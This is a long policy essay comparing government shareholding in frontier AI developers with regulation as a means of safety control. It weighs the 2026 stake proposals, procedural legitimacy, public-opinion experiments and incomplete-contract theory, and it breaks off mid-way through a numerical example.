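# Government Ownership as a Tool of AI Safety Control: Speed and Flexibility Against Procedural Legitimacy

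## What a government can do to an AI company as regulator and as owner

Ownership-based safety control is the use of a government's rights as a shareholder to change how an AI company trains, tests, secures or releases its models. The government can vote its shares, veto a decision, appoint a director or make a request to the managers. In regulation, an agency issues binding rules and orders under a statute. The choice between the two became a practical one in the United States in 2025 and 2026, when the federal government took stakes in dozens of private companies and people in politics and industry proposed the same for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

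Much of the disagreement concerns procedure. An agency that wants to bind a company must usually announce its plan, hear objections, give reasons and defend the result if someone sues, but a shareholder does not normally have to explain its votes.

Suppose an outside tester sends officials a result on a Friday afternoon suggesting that a model due for release on Monday may enable serious cyberattacks. The company has the same result and thinks the risk is acceptable. The officials' options before Monday depend on their powers, which are very different for a regulator and a shareholder.

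### The regulator's tools

A regulator has only the powers that a statute gives it. Congress can pass a statute that forbids a practice, sets penalties or puts an agency in charge of a class of risks, but that takes longer than a few days. Under such a statute, the agency can write rules that bind every company of a certain kind. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies act, requires notice-and-comment rulemaking for most rules: the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, and answers the main ones in the final rule. This usually takes many months, so a new rule would come far too late in an emergency that unfolds over days. An existing rule might help if its drafters foresaw the danger.

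Under a licensing system, the company may not act until the agency permits it, as with the operator of a nuclear power plant. The officials in the weekend case would only have to withhold or suspend that permission.

An order binds one company on one matter. The agency ordinarily hears the company first, but some statutes allow an emergency order that takes effect at once, with the usual procedure afterwards. Under such a statute, officials could impose a safety hold, a temporary order not to train, deploy or release a particular model, and the company would break the law by ignoring it. Without such a statute, they have to ask the company to hold off voluntarily or use a power that Congress wrote for another purpose. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled its most advanced models to comply with an export control directive (Avcioglu, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid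 Washington pressure*, 2026).

### The owner's tools

A shareholder's powers come from company law and contract, and they are narrower than the word "owner" suggests. Under the law of Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, the board of directors manages the company and the shareholders elect the board. Shareholders also vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter (the company's founding document), but not on when a product is released. An investor who wants more power has to negotiate for it. Private-equity funds do not typically invest without covenants (promises about how the company will behave), rights to information, and rights to withhold consent, according to Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026).

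The table gives the usual position for each type of holding when the government has bargained for nothing extra.

| Type of holding | What the government can compel | What it can only request |
|---|---|---|
| Passive minority stake | Its portion of any dividend; a look at certain company records, for a proper purpose | Everything to do with models |
| Voting minority stake | The same, plus the counting of its votes on directors, mergers and charter changes | A delay, a test, a briefing |
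| Board seat | Entry to board meetings, access to the board's papers, one vote among the directors | Any step that the other directors do not support |
| Golden share | A halt to the decisions on its list | Anything off the list |
| Controlling stake (more than half of the votes) | New directors and, through them, new managers | Obedience from managers until the board has acted |
| Full ownership | Whatever the board can lawfully order | The staff's willingness to stay |

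On the Friday, a passive shareholder can do little more than write a letter. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect a company's books, but they must give the company five business days to respond before going to court, and that deadline would fall after the release. The federal stake in Intel is passive because it came without a board seat and the government agreed to vote with the board. Some federal holdings give even less control, such as warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance and carry no vote until the holder uses them.

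A government with 5% of the votes cannot win a vote that the other shareholders oppose, and the next vote may be months away. An ordinary stake gives even less power at some companies, where a special class of shares elects most of the directors. The stake is useful mainly for access to managers, who take a large shareholder's calls and respond faster when that shareholder also decides on export permits.

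If the government has a board seat, its director can ask for test results, press for an urgent meeting and argue for a delay, but the rest of the board can outvote her. She also owes her duties to the company, which limits what she may report to the department that chose her.

A golden share gives its holder a veto or other special rights over named decisions, whatever fraction of the company it represents. The US government has one in U.S. Steel, with a veto over matters such as plant closures. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* uses the term for partial equity stakes in general, which obscures the purpose of a golden share. A 5% stake in a company's ordinary shares comes with no veto, and a golden share may have no investment value. Of the minority holdings, only a golden share could block Monday's release outright, and only if its terms covered model releases.

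A government with more than half of a company's votes can replace the directors, and the new board can tell the managers to wait. In a private company, the government can often replace them by written consent, without a meeting. The Commerce Department seems to value having a majority over a smaller stake. According to Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*, which draws on reporting by Reuters, the department asked Pure Lithium, a battery startup, for 51% in July 2026. The company offered 9.9% and stayed independent when the department would not lower its demand. Full ownership also removes the other shareholders, who could otherwise sue the government for running the company against their interests.

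A right to block decisions is also much more useful if the company's own procedures require a fresh approval before it releases a model. In the weekend case, the company has already scheduled the release. Without that requirement, the schedule would stand even if a shareholder defeated every new motion or a group of directors tied every vote.

### The proposals of 2026

The most concrete offer came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who suggested giving the US government 5% of the company, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Avcioglu. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's March funding round. The offer was part of a wider arrangement in which Washington would also hold 5% of the other leading US developers, potentially Anthropic, Google and Meta, through a vehicle like a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment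 fund). SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reported that none of those companies had said whether they would join. It is unclear whether OpenAI would go ahead alone.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quotes a person familiar with the talks who called them "very preliminary". A deal would probably need an act of Congress. For Intel, the administration relied on the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law on semiconductor subsidies, but the Cato Institute objects that the act doesn't expressly authorize taking stock. Altman argued for the stake on the grounds that the public should share in the gains from AI. No account reports that he offered the government a veto or a board seat.

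The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would impose a one-time tax that companies would pay in shares. It covers any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or "AI services", a term the bill ties to models whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of every class, and the Treasury would get voting rights with its stake. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, halving every existing holder's portion. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google and Meta, would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest.

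A new body inside the Treasury Department, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast all the votes. The President would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would use its votes to place as many representatives as it could on each company's board. Those directors would have to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interest. Nobody could challenge a board decision for serving those goals.

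With exactly half the shares, the commission could defeat any motion that needs a majority, but could pass one only if some of the other shareholders agreed or stayed away. The number of directors it could elect would depend on each company's voting rules. An evenly split board could block Monday's release if the company's procedures required board approval, but otherwise could not order a stop. Companies that resisted might make the commission stronger, because the penalty for underpaying the tax uses 60% instead of 50%.

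Two other clauses matter for safety. The first would bar the commission from voting its shares in competing AI companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. A hold on one developer's model would not breach this clause, but the same hold on three rivals at once might, and officials would most want to act on all developers when a danger is common to all frontier models. The second would require the commission to publish, at least once a quarter, each matter on which it voted and how it voted, but not to give notice beforehand or reasons at any time. A yearly report would add the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company. But the bill also bars anyone who sits on such a board from being a commissioner, so, read literally, this reporting requirement would cover nobody.

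BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists the bill, S. 4825, as in committee since its introduction on 18 June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) rated its passage unlikely while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, but pending bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January. A new version would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

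TIME magazine asked Trump whether the government might take stakes like the one in Intel in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports his answer of 1 October: "I might. Maybe I could do that." In the same interview he rejected nationalizing the frontier labs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Reportedly Wants The Fed To Stop Raising Rates*. He had just described the Intel stake as the sort of thing to ask for when the government helps a company out of a difficulty, which is a commercial reason unrelated to safety.

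Not all of his officials share the interest. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, answered "I hope not" on 16 September when a television interviewer asked about government ownership of AI companies. According to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes in AI*, he did not want government "in the middle" of such large businesses and preferred to enforce existing law when products fail. He objects to government shares and new rules, but not to using government leverage over the companies. A month later, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he promised to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that would not work with the government.

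As of early July, Anthropic had not discussed a government stake in itself with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). It has been more supportive of public funds in general. Axios notes that it supports capital accounts for the public, with priority for people in jobs exposed to AI. The findings in the Senate bill also quote Anthropic's proposal for a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread the wealth. The bill's drafters chose the quotation to show industry support, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept their terms.

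No agreement on a stake in a frontier AI developer has been reported since October. At the start of December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* listed chipmakers, miners and a steelmaker among the federal holdings and treated Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI developers use, as the possible next addition. Trump said in late November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026) found no sign of talks.

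Only 15 of the 41 deals have closed, according to *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* by the Cato Institute, which keeps the count. Another four have partly closed, and 22 have only been announced. The same piece describes a clause in the Senate's annual defence bill that would give the Pentagon express authority until 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. The clause does not cover AI developers.

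Washington has meanwhile dealt with the AI developers through a voluntary accord on internal controls. At a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors of model safety by the end of the month. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. An active shareholder might ask for much the same, but the government obtained these promises without owning shares in any of the developers.

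### Stakes that share wealth and stakes that control conduct

People who favour public stakes in AI companies do not all want the same thing from them. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, published by the legal publication Lawfare on 5 November, Wu (2026) asks which ownership mechanisms redistribute AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. A stake can do one without the other. Non-voting shares could pay every citizen a yearly dividend but give officials no say over the company's releases. A golden share with a veto over releases could let officials stop a launch without ever paying a dividend.

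From what is public so far, OpenAI's 5% is about wealth, while the Sanders bill seeks both wealth and control. Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presents the commission's votes as a way to block decisions that hurt the public, and Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow the technology down. The same fund would pay the public 5% of its average market value each year, so a commission that held back a lucrative model would risk shrinking those payments.

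Norway is the usual warning here. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that the Norwegian government's large holdings in oil companies did not make those companies greener, and that dependence on their profits made the government slower to act on climate. The essay recommends pursuing the two goals with separate instruments. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, is more favorable to shareholding but reaches a similar position. He would put small stakes into a separate fund, and a summary of his argument adds limited votes and firewalls to keep politicians away from both the AI systems and the regulators' decisions. His design protects the regulator's independence but gives up most of what a safety official would want from the shares.

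A wealth stake can affect safety even without a vote. Axios points out that if the government owned 5% of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit a release. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation by the autumn, which would make such a stake worth $70 billion. Officials in the weekend case would then be weighing a cyberattack risk against the value of the Treasury's shares, with no additional power to act on their decision.

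The terms of a stake are a better guide to its type than its label. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026), also published by Lawfare, calls the existing federal stakes "bids for control, without an exit strategy". On paper, that description fits the veto in U.S. Steel well but the stake in Intel poorly. However, a government that also regulates a company, buys from it and taxes it may be able to influence its decisions without a formal right to do so.

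Supporters of using government ownership to make AI safer argue that a government with the right shares in a company could act faster, more flexibly and with better information than a regulator to stop a dangerous training run or release. Critics answer that the same shares would let officials exercise public power without giving notice or reasons, involving the people affected, or facing review by a court.

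## Notice, reasons, participation and review: what procedural legitimacy asks for

The critics' complaint is about procedural legitimacy, which makes a decision acceptable because of how officials made it, whatever its results. In American law, four administrative duties are supposed to provide it: notice, reasons, participation and review. They come partly from the APA and partly from later court decisions, many from the 1960s and 1970s. Each guards against a different kind of error or abuse, and some take far longer than others.

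### The four duties

Notice means telling the people affected what officials intend to do, and under which legal power, early enough for them to respond. Without it, a company can break a rule it never had a chance to obey. Having to name a legal power also makes officials check that they have one. Notice by itself need not take long. A new rule must normally be published 30 days before it takes effect, but officials can give notice of an urgent order by phone an hour beforehand.

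The duty to give reasons requires officials to state, when they decide, what facts they found and why those facts led to the decision. In the textbook account, as law professors Farber and O'Connell describe it, a court checks whether the reasons an agency gave when it acted fit what Congress told it to do. Government lawyers therefore cannot defend a bad decision with a better argument invented for the trial. Having to give reasons also makes it harder for officials to hide a motive, such as a wish to punish a company whose chief executive criticized the President, and it exposes careless thinking. Officials could explain a hold on one dangerous model in a page written in an afternoon, while the explanation for a major rule can run to hundreds of pages and take months.

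Participation lets people submit evidence and arguments before the decision, and officials have to consider them. This gives officials information they lack, because a company knows things about its model that they don't, and outsiders know about harms that the company would rather not disclose. Participation is usually the slowest of the duties, since people need weeks to prepare comments and officials need longer to answer them. When an order concerns a single company, often only that company has a right to a hearing.

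Review means that someone independent of the officials, usually a court, can examine the decision and cancel it or send it back. It guards against officials who exceed their powers, and it gives them a reason to take the other duties seriously. Because review comes after the decision, it causes no delay unless a judge suspends the decision in the meantime. But since the early 1990s some scholars have argued that burdensome procedures and the threat of lawsuits make agencies slow to write rules at all, an effect they call ossification. The evidence is disputed. *Valuing Administrative Democracy* (Feinstein and Walters, 2026) cites an empirical study whose results count against the claim.

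### A safety rule from draft to lawsuit

Suppose Congress has created an AI safety agency with the power to write testing standards. The agency wants a rule barring developers from releasing any model above a certain training size until an outside laboratory has tested how well the model can carry out cyberattacks and the agency has had 14 days to read the results.

According to Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*, rulemaking begins long before the public notice. Agency staff collect test data, estimate what the rule would cost and write a draft. If the rule is important enough, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it and can reject it when the expected costs exceed the expected benefits. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must identify the legal authority for the rule and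 describe what it would do.

Anyone can now comment. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, gives "interested persons" the chance to submit "written data, views, or arguments", and the agency decides whether to hold oral hearings as well. A large developer complains that 14 days is too long to hold back a finished product. A security researcher shows that the laboratory tests one copy of a model working alone, although the worst attacks involve hundreds of copies working together. A university group points out that the size limit would catch its weather model, which cannot write code.

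The agency must consider these comments and answer the significant ones. Its staff exempt weather models, add a test with many copies, and keep the 14 days, explaining why they need that long to read the results. To add anything that nobody could have foreseen from the notice, they would have to give notice again. They publish the final rule with what the act calls a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, though these statements are now usually long.

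The developer sues anyway. The judges ask whether Congress authorized such a rule, whether the agency followed the required steps, and whether its explanation makes sense given the evidence. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended enforcement of an air-pollution rule partly because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not given a reasoned response to a public comment. A contested rule can take years to go from draft to judgment.

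A safety hold on one named model would be an order under the APA, which defines adjudication as the process of making an order. *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022) argues that lawyers have misunderstood this part of the statute. On its reading, agencies start with inspections, investigations and conferences, which settle the vast majority of cases, and use more formal procedures later if a case needs them. An official who phones a developer about a bad test result would be at an early stage of adjudication, and a developer that refused to delay its model could insist on the later stages.

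### Legality, elections and results

A decision can follow good procedure and still be illegal. An agency might announce its plan, hear everyone and explain itself well, then issue a rule that Congress never authorized. Conversely, if Congress passed a valid law that let an official halt any model without giving reasons, the halt would be legal, but the company could still fairly complain about the procedure.

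Elections give a President a claim to authority that civil servants lack. But voters choose among a few candidates on every issue at once, so they can hardly use an election to approve or reject a single hold. Good results are also separate from procedural legitimacy, because officials can prevent a disaster by luck or after a careless process.

Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who wrote about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from governing as citizens want, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt, another EU scholar, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how open, accountable and inclusive the process between the two is. Notice, reasons and review belong mostly to throughput. Participation contributes to input as well, though commenters are not a representative sample of voters.

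Schmidt also argues that good results can partly make up for weak public influence, and vice versa, but that a good process, or throughput, doesn't make up for failure in either. A corrupt or secretive process, however, damages trust in everything else. If she is right, better procedure would do little to make an unwelcome hold popular, but a suspicious procedure could discredit a hold that people would otherwise have welcomed.

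### Why procedure might matter

Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, argues that an official who explains a decision treats the person affected as a citizen entitled to an explanation, while one who refuses relies on force alone. This argument applies even if the decision is wrong or the explanation persuades no one. It would also apply to a company, though less strongly, because the people behind the company are citizens but the company itself has no dignity to offend.

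In a 1975 article, *The Reformation of American Administrative Law*, Richard Stewart described the idea that an agency that adequately considers all affected interests acts like a small legislature and has a similar kind of legitimacy. He warned that wide participation would take resources and time, and that political bargaining might threaten the impartiality of decisions. Representation is also uneven in practice. Feinstein and Walters cite studies in which wealthy and well-organized groups dominate the comments on proposed rules. For a rule on frontier models, the developers would have most of the data and lawyers.

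The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people are more willing to accept an authority's decisions, even decisions that go against them, when they think it treated them fairly. *Exploring Citizen Assessments of Unilateral Executive Authority* (2016) studies a similar question about presidents who act alone. In its experiments, whether the President had complied with constitutional rules significantly affected how legitimate people thought the action was. If Tyler is right, a government that explains its holds will meet less resistance to the next one, and so recover some of the time it spends on procedure.

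### Bagley's objection

The best-known attack on these ideas is *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019), by a law professor at the University of Michigan. Bagley accepts that procedure has some role in preserving legitimacy and in preventing capture, where an industry takes control of its regulator. But he thinks it serves these ends less directly than lawyers assume and may even undermine them. He calls the usual story about legitimacy and accountability "overdrawn and harmful".

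He argues in part that lawyers worry about irregular procedure and assume that the public does too, when most people have never heard of these debates. Kirgis (2024), in *Dissecting the Procedure Fetish*, singles out as compelling the example of the Federal Reserve and the Defense Department, which are unusually well regarded although they use little procedure and public comment. The example shows that an institution can keep the public's respect without notice-and-comment rulemaking. It is weaker evidence against giving reasons, because the Federal Reserve publishes a statement and minutes for each of its regular meetings on interest rates.

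Bagley also considers who benefits from procedure. In *The Procedure Fetish*, a Notice & Comment blog post on the article, he observes that Republican politicians who want less regulation keep proposing more procedure for regulators because they know it will slow them down. He mainly criticizes people on the left who go along with this in the name of accountability. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, he proposes judging the administrative state by how well it works, which is what Scharpf calls output legitimacy. He accepts some procedure, sees the choice as a matter of balancing efficiency, legal rights and accountability, and says lawyers have little good evidence about how most procedures affect that balance.

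The objection persuaded some of his colleagues. In *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, Kovacs predicts that the article will become a classic and accepts that it refutes the claim that agencies need procedure to be legitimate.

But if Mashaw is correct, a right to an explanation doesn't disappear because a survey finds that most people are indifferent to it. Procedure can also improve decisions, as with the security researcher's comment on the imagined testing rule. And Bagley's complaint about delay applies much more to comment periods than to reasons, which officials can write quickly for a single order. He is most convincing on rulemaking for a fast-moving technology, because developers can keep doing what the rule would forbid until it takes effect.

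### The President as the source of accountability

Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, offered a different basis for agencies' authority in *Presidential Administration* (2001). She argued that agencies are most legitimate when the President directs them, because the whole country votes for the President and voters then know whom to reward or blame. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court similarly traced the legitimacy of executive officials to a chain of command from the President.

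On this view, a cabinet secretary who votes the government's shares on the President's instructions already has democratic authority without a comment period. The commission in the Sanders bill would have less, because the President could dismiss its members only for cause.

Kagan's argument depends on the public being able to see what the President did. Nina Mendelson, a law professor, objects that the White House staff are a particularly opaque bureaucracy themselves, so more White House control could reduce agencies' legitimacy. A second-term President also never faces the voters again. Both objections are stronger when an aide arranges a hold in a private call than when the President announces it publicly.

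### What the experiments found

In *Legitimizing Agencies*, Feinstein (2024) tested these rival theories on 9,078 Americans, half of them Trump voters and half Biden voters. Each person read about one decision: a rule on payday loans, a limit on truckers' hours, or permission for power plants to release 10% more pollution. Some also read a passage about how the agency decided. One version described trained staff, protected from political pressure, who wrote the policy and a technical report explaining it. Other versions described opportunities for the public to take part, or the President's control over the agency. Everyone then rated the decision's legitimacy from 1 to 7.

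The comparison group read a neutral description of about the same length, so that text length alone would not raise the scores. The table gives the average difference from that group. An asterisk marks differences unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.05).

| What people read about | Payday loans | Truckers' hours | Power-plant pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts protected from politics, who gave reasons | +0.22* | +0.19* | +0.23* |
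| Public participation | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Presidential control | −0.27* | −0.04 | +0.16 |

Only expertise reliably raised the scores, and the increase was small, about one-ninth to one-seventh of a standard deviation. The experiment can't separate the effect of the experts' independence from the effect of their reasons. Participation had positive effects, but they could have been due to chance. Presidential control had no consistent effect, mainly because people's reactions depended on who the President was. Trump voters rated the trucking and pollution decisions about 0.55 and 0.63 points higher when they read that Trump had influenced the decisions, but they rated the trucking decision 0.42 points lower when they read that Biden had influenced it. In later experiments, *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion* (Feinstein, 2025) found that presidential control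 didn't make people see agencies as more accountable either.

The content of the decision seems to have mattered far more. The pollution decision scored about two points lower than the others, a gap roughly nine times the effect of expertise. Feinstein suggests that its unpopularity may explain this, though people may also see the EPA differently from the other agencies. Still, legitimacy ratings averaged 0.35 points above ratings of support, so some people regarded a decision as legitimate even though they disliked it.

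To answer Bagley directly, Feinstein and Walters told 4,050 people that the Federal Aviation Administration might raise the retirement age for pilots from 65 to 75, and described to each of them one of nine ways the agency could decide. They averaged eight ratings, including fairness and trustworthiness, into a score from 1 to 7. Compared with a decision the agency made alone, ordinary notice and comment raised the score by only 0.15 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Notice and comment with active outreach to groups that might otherwise stay silent raised it by 0.46. Negotiation among airlines, unions, safety advocates and passengers, followed by a comment period, raised it by 0.63, about half a standard deviation.

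They then asked 1,800 people to choose between pairs of procedures that took different amounts of time. People preferred ordinary notice and comment to a quick process without it until the added delay reached about four years. This counts against Bagley's guess that the public doesn't care. But even the fastest option added four months, and nothing dangerous happened while the agency deliberated about pilots, so we can learn little from the results about what people would accept when a harmful model is due for release within days.

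Feinstein and Walters acknowledge that these studies also made people read about procedures they would rarely notice in real life. They also review an earlier experiment by Alexander Ruder and Neal Woods on food and drug regulation. Fair procedures didn't generally make the rules seem more legitimate in that experiment, but telling people that the agency had skipped fair procedures could lower their opinion, which is close to Schmidt's asymmetry.

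*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) challenges Tyler's claim about acceptance more directly. It points out that a fair process must first make people think it was fair, and that belief must then make them more willing to accept the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that consulting people raises their fairness rating by 0.5 points, and each extra point of perceived fairness raises their acceptance by 0.4. The consultation then raises acceptance by only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. Getting the outcome they wanted raises people's acceptance directly and also makes them judge the process as fairer.

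Most earlier research had not measured the whole chain from procedure to acceptance of the decision. Of 500 articles the team surveyed, 52 experimentally varied the procedure, and only three of those measured acceptance. The team therefore ran 27 experiments, 18 with imagined decisions and nine in the field, plus another to check the results. In a typical imagined case, people said whether they wanted a ban on religious symbols in local schools. They then learned whether experts, politicians or a referendum had decided the matter, and what the decision was. Across the experiments, getting the preferred outcome was by far the strongest influence on acceptance. The team also found no sign that fair procedure increased acceptance more among losers than among winners.

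In a separate survey experiment and case study, Esaiasson and his coauthors found that politicians gain more from listening and explaining than from following majority opinion. However, people who lost the argument found it hard to believe that anyone had listened to them. A developer that expected to earn billions from a release would probably resent a hold however carefully officials explained it. Giving reasons would have to be justified instead by its ability to expose mistakes and hidden motives.

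### A correct hold without an explanation

Suppose that in the Friday case a cabinet secretary has the power to impose a safety hold and uses it that evening. She gives the company no reasons and forbids it to mention the order. The company cancels Monday's release and blames a technical fault. Months later, further tests prove her right by showing that the model would have helped amateurs shut down hospital computer systems.

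The company had some notice, since it received the order. It had no chance to argue against the hold, though in this case its argument would have been wrong. The lack of reasons harms it most. Its engineers don't know which ability alarmed the government, so they can't fix it. Its directors can't tell whether the hold is a response to a real emergency or a favour to a competitor.

A page of reasons on the Friday would have let the engineers start work the next morning and given a judge something to test. There is a good case for putting review first, since a court could force the secretary to explain herself, and review would have mattered most if the hold had been a mistake. But a lawsuit takes time, and judges tend to defer to officials on technical dangers.

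Of the missing procedures, notice matters most to the public. Without it, hospitals don't know to strengthen their systems, other developers don't know to check their own models, and voters can't judge a decision they never hear about, so even Kagan's version of accountability fails. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed announcement could tell attackers where to look. But the secretary could have given the company the details in confidence and told the public only that a hold existed and that it concerned cyberattacks. Neither step would have delayed the model's removal from the market.

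## The argument that ownership is faster and more flexible

Supporters of ownership-based safety control could make the case for its speed and flexibility in four steps:

1. The risks of frontier AI change faster than agencies can write rules about them.
2. Nobody can list all the dangerous cases in advance.
3. An owner may decide cases that no rule or contract has listed.
4. Therefore, government ownership controls AI risk better than rules alone.

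The claims about rules are mostly right. The claim about owners holds only for some owners, and would not hold for a government with a small stake. The conclusion also rests on comparing ownership with rules alone, although a regulator can issue orders and withhold licences too.

### How long rules take

*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, followed 16 significant rules from start to finish. The rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO picked them at random from rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008, on subjects such as vehicles, pollution, food, drugs and securities. It warns that the sample doesn't represent all rules and that the agencies could supply little data of their own. The sample also leaves out any rule that an agency abandoned.

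A later study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarizes, found that rules with large economic effects took an average of about 2.5 years from when they first appeared on the government's regulatory agenda. The average was almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency, and over four years when an agency had asked for early comments before proposing a rule, though agencies may ask for early comments mainly on their hardest rules.

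Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the ossification claim on decades of federal rules and found little evidence that extra procedures had seriously slowed agencies down. But their data include many routine rules. A safety standard for frontier models would be non-routine and contested, so the GAO and Public Citizen figures are a better guide to how long it would take.

Some of that time goes to requirements other than the four administrative duties. Officials told GAO that two older statutes took them more effort than the White House's newer requirements. One requires agencies to get approval before they collect information, and the other requires them to study a rule's effects on small firms. Congress could exempt an AI safety agency from both without changing the four duties.

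Frontier models become outdated much faster than agencies make rules. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, write that these models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. If a developer replaces its best model every four months, it will go through 12 generations during a four-year rulemaking. It will still go through three if the agency matches the fastest rulemaking in GAO's sample.

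But a rule doesn't go out of date with every release. The imagined rule on outside cyberattack tests would apply to all 12 generations. Numerical thresholds go out of date much sooner. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. By January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, had built a leading reasoning model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments, but a fixed cost threshold would still have been a poor guide to which models were dangerous.

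It is also unfair to compare the years needed to write a rule with the minutes needed to cast a shareholder vote, because the government has to acquire the shares first. Acquiring a stake in OpenAI would probably require an act of Congress, as a new safety statute would.

### Deciding what nobody foresaw

The economic theory behind the argument comes from Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), which starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete. Two firms cannot specify what each must do in every situation, because they can't foresee them all and because writing contracts takes time and money. So a contract grants some specific rights, such as a right to 1,000 parts a month at a set price, and the asset's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart call this power residual rights of control, and they define ownership as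 holding those rights.

A safety agreement is incomplete in the same way. Suppose a developer promises the government not to release any model that can help amateurs make a biological weapon. Testers then find that its new model is harmless in biology but very good at talking bank employees into handing over passwords. The promise doesn't cover that, so the company's board decides whether to release the model, a decision the government could make if it owned the company.

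Winter and Bullock give reasons to expect such gaps. Even an AI system's developers may not know at first what it can do. Legislators have also misjudged simpler technologies. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reportedly found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Winter and Bullock thought a company could probably have released an equally capable model to everyone, without warning, and broken no law.

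That last gap existed because there were hardly any rules, though, not because the rules had failed to foresee something. A legislature can forbid releases that create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or major infrastructure damage without listing every method of causing harm, and it can leave an agency to judge each model. The agency would then hold the residual control rights without owning anything.

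An owner's power over unforeseen cases also depends on the size of its stake, because a company's board normally decides them. In 2015 the French state held 15% of the carmaker Renault but wanted more votes to defeat a proposal about shareholders' voting rights. According to R Street, France's economy minister spent about $1.3 billion to raise the stake temporarily to almost 20%. The 5% that Altman offered would leave nearly every unforeseen decision with OpenAI's existing directors.

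A golden share still requires the government and the company to list the decisions it covers. If they list only the release of new models, the share will not help when the danger comes from a model that the company uses only for internal research. But they do not have to list the grounds for refusal, so an official can block a release because of a danger that nobody had thought of when they wrote the terms.

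### A numerical example

Suppose developers plan 100 releases, 20 dangerous and 80 safe. Each dangerous release does 10 units of harm, and each safe release that officials block loses 1 unit of benefit. A rule stops the 12 dangerous releases its drafters foresaw and mistakenly stops 8 safe ones. Eight dangerous models still reach the public, so the total loss is 8 × 10 + 8 × 1 = 88 units.

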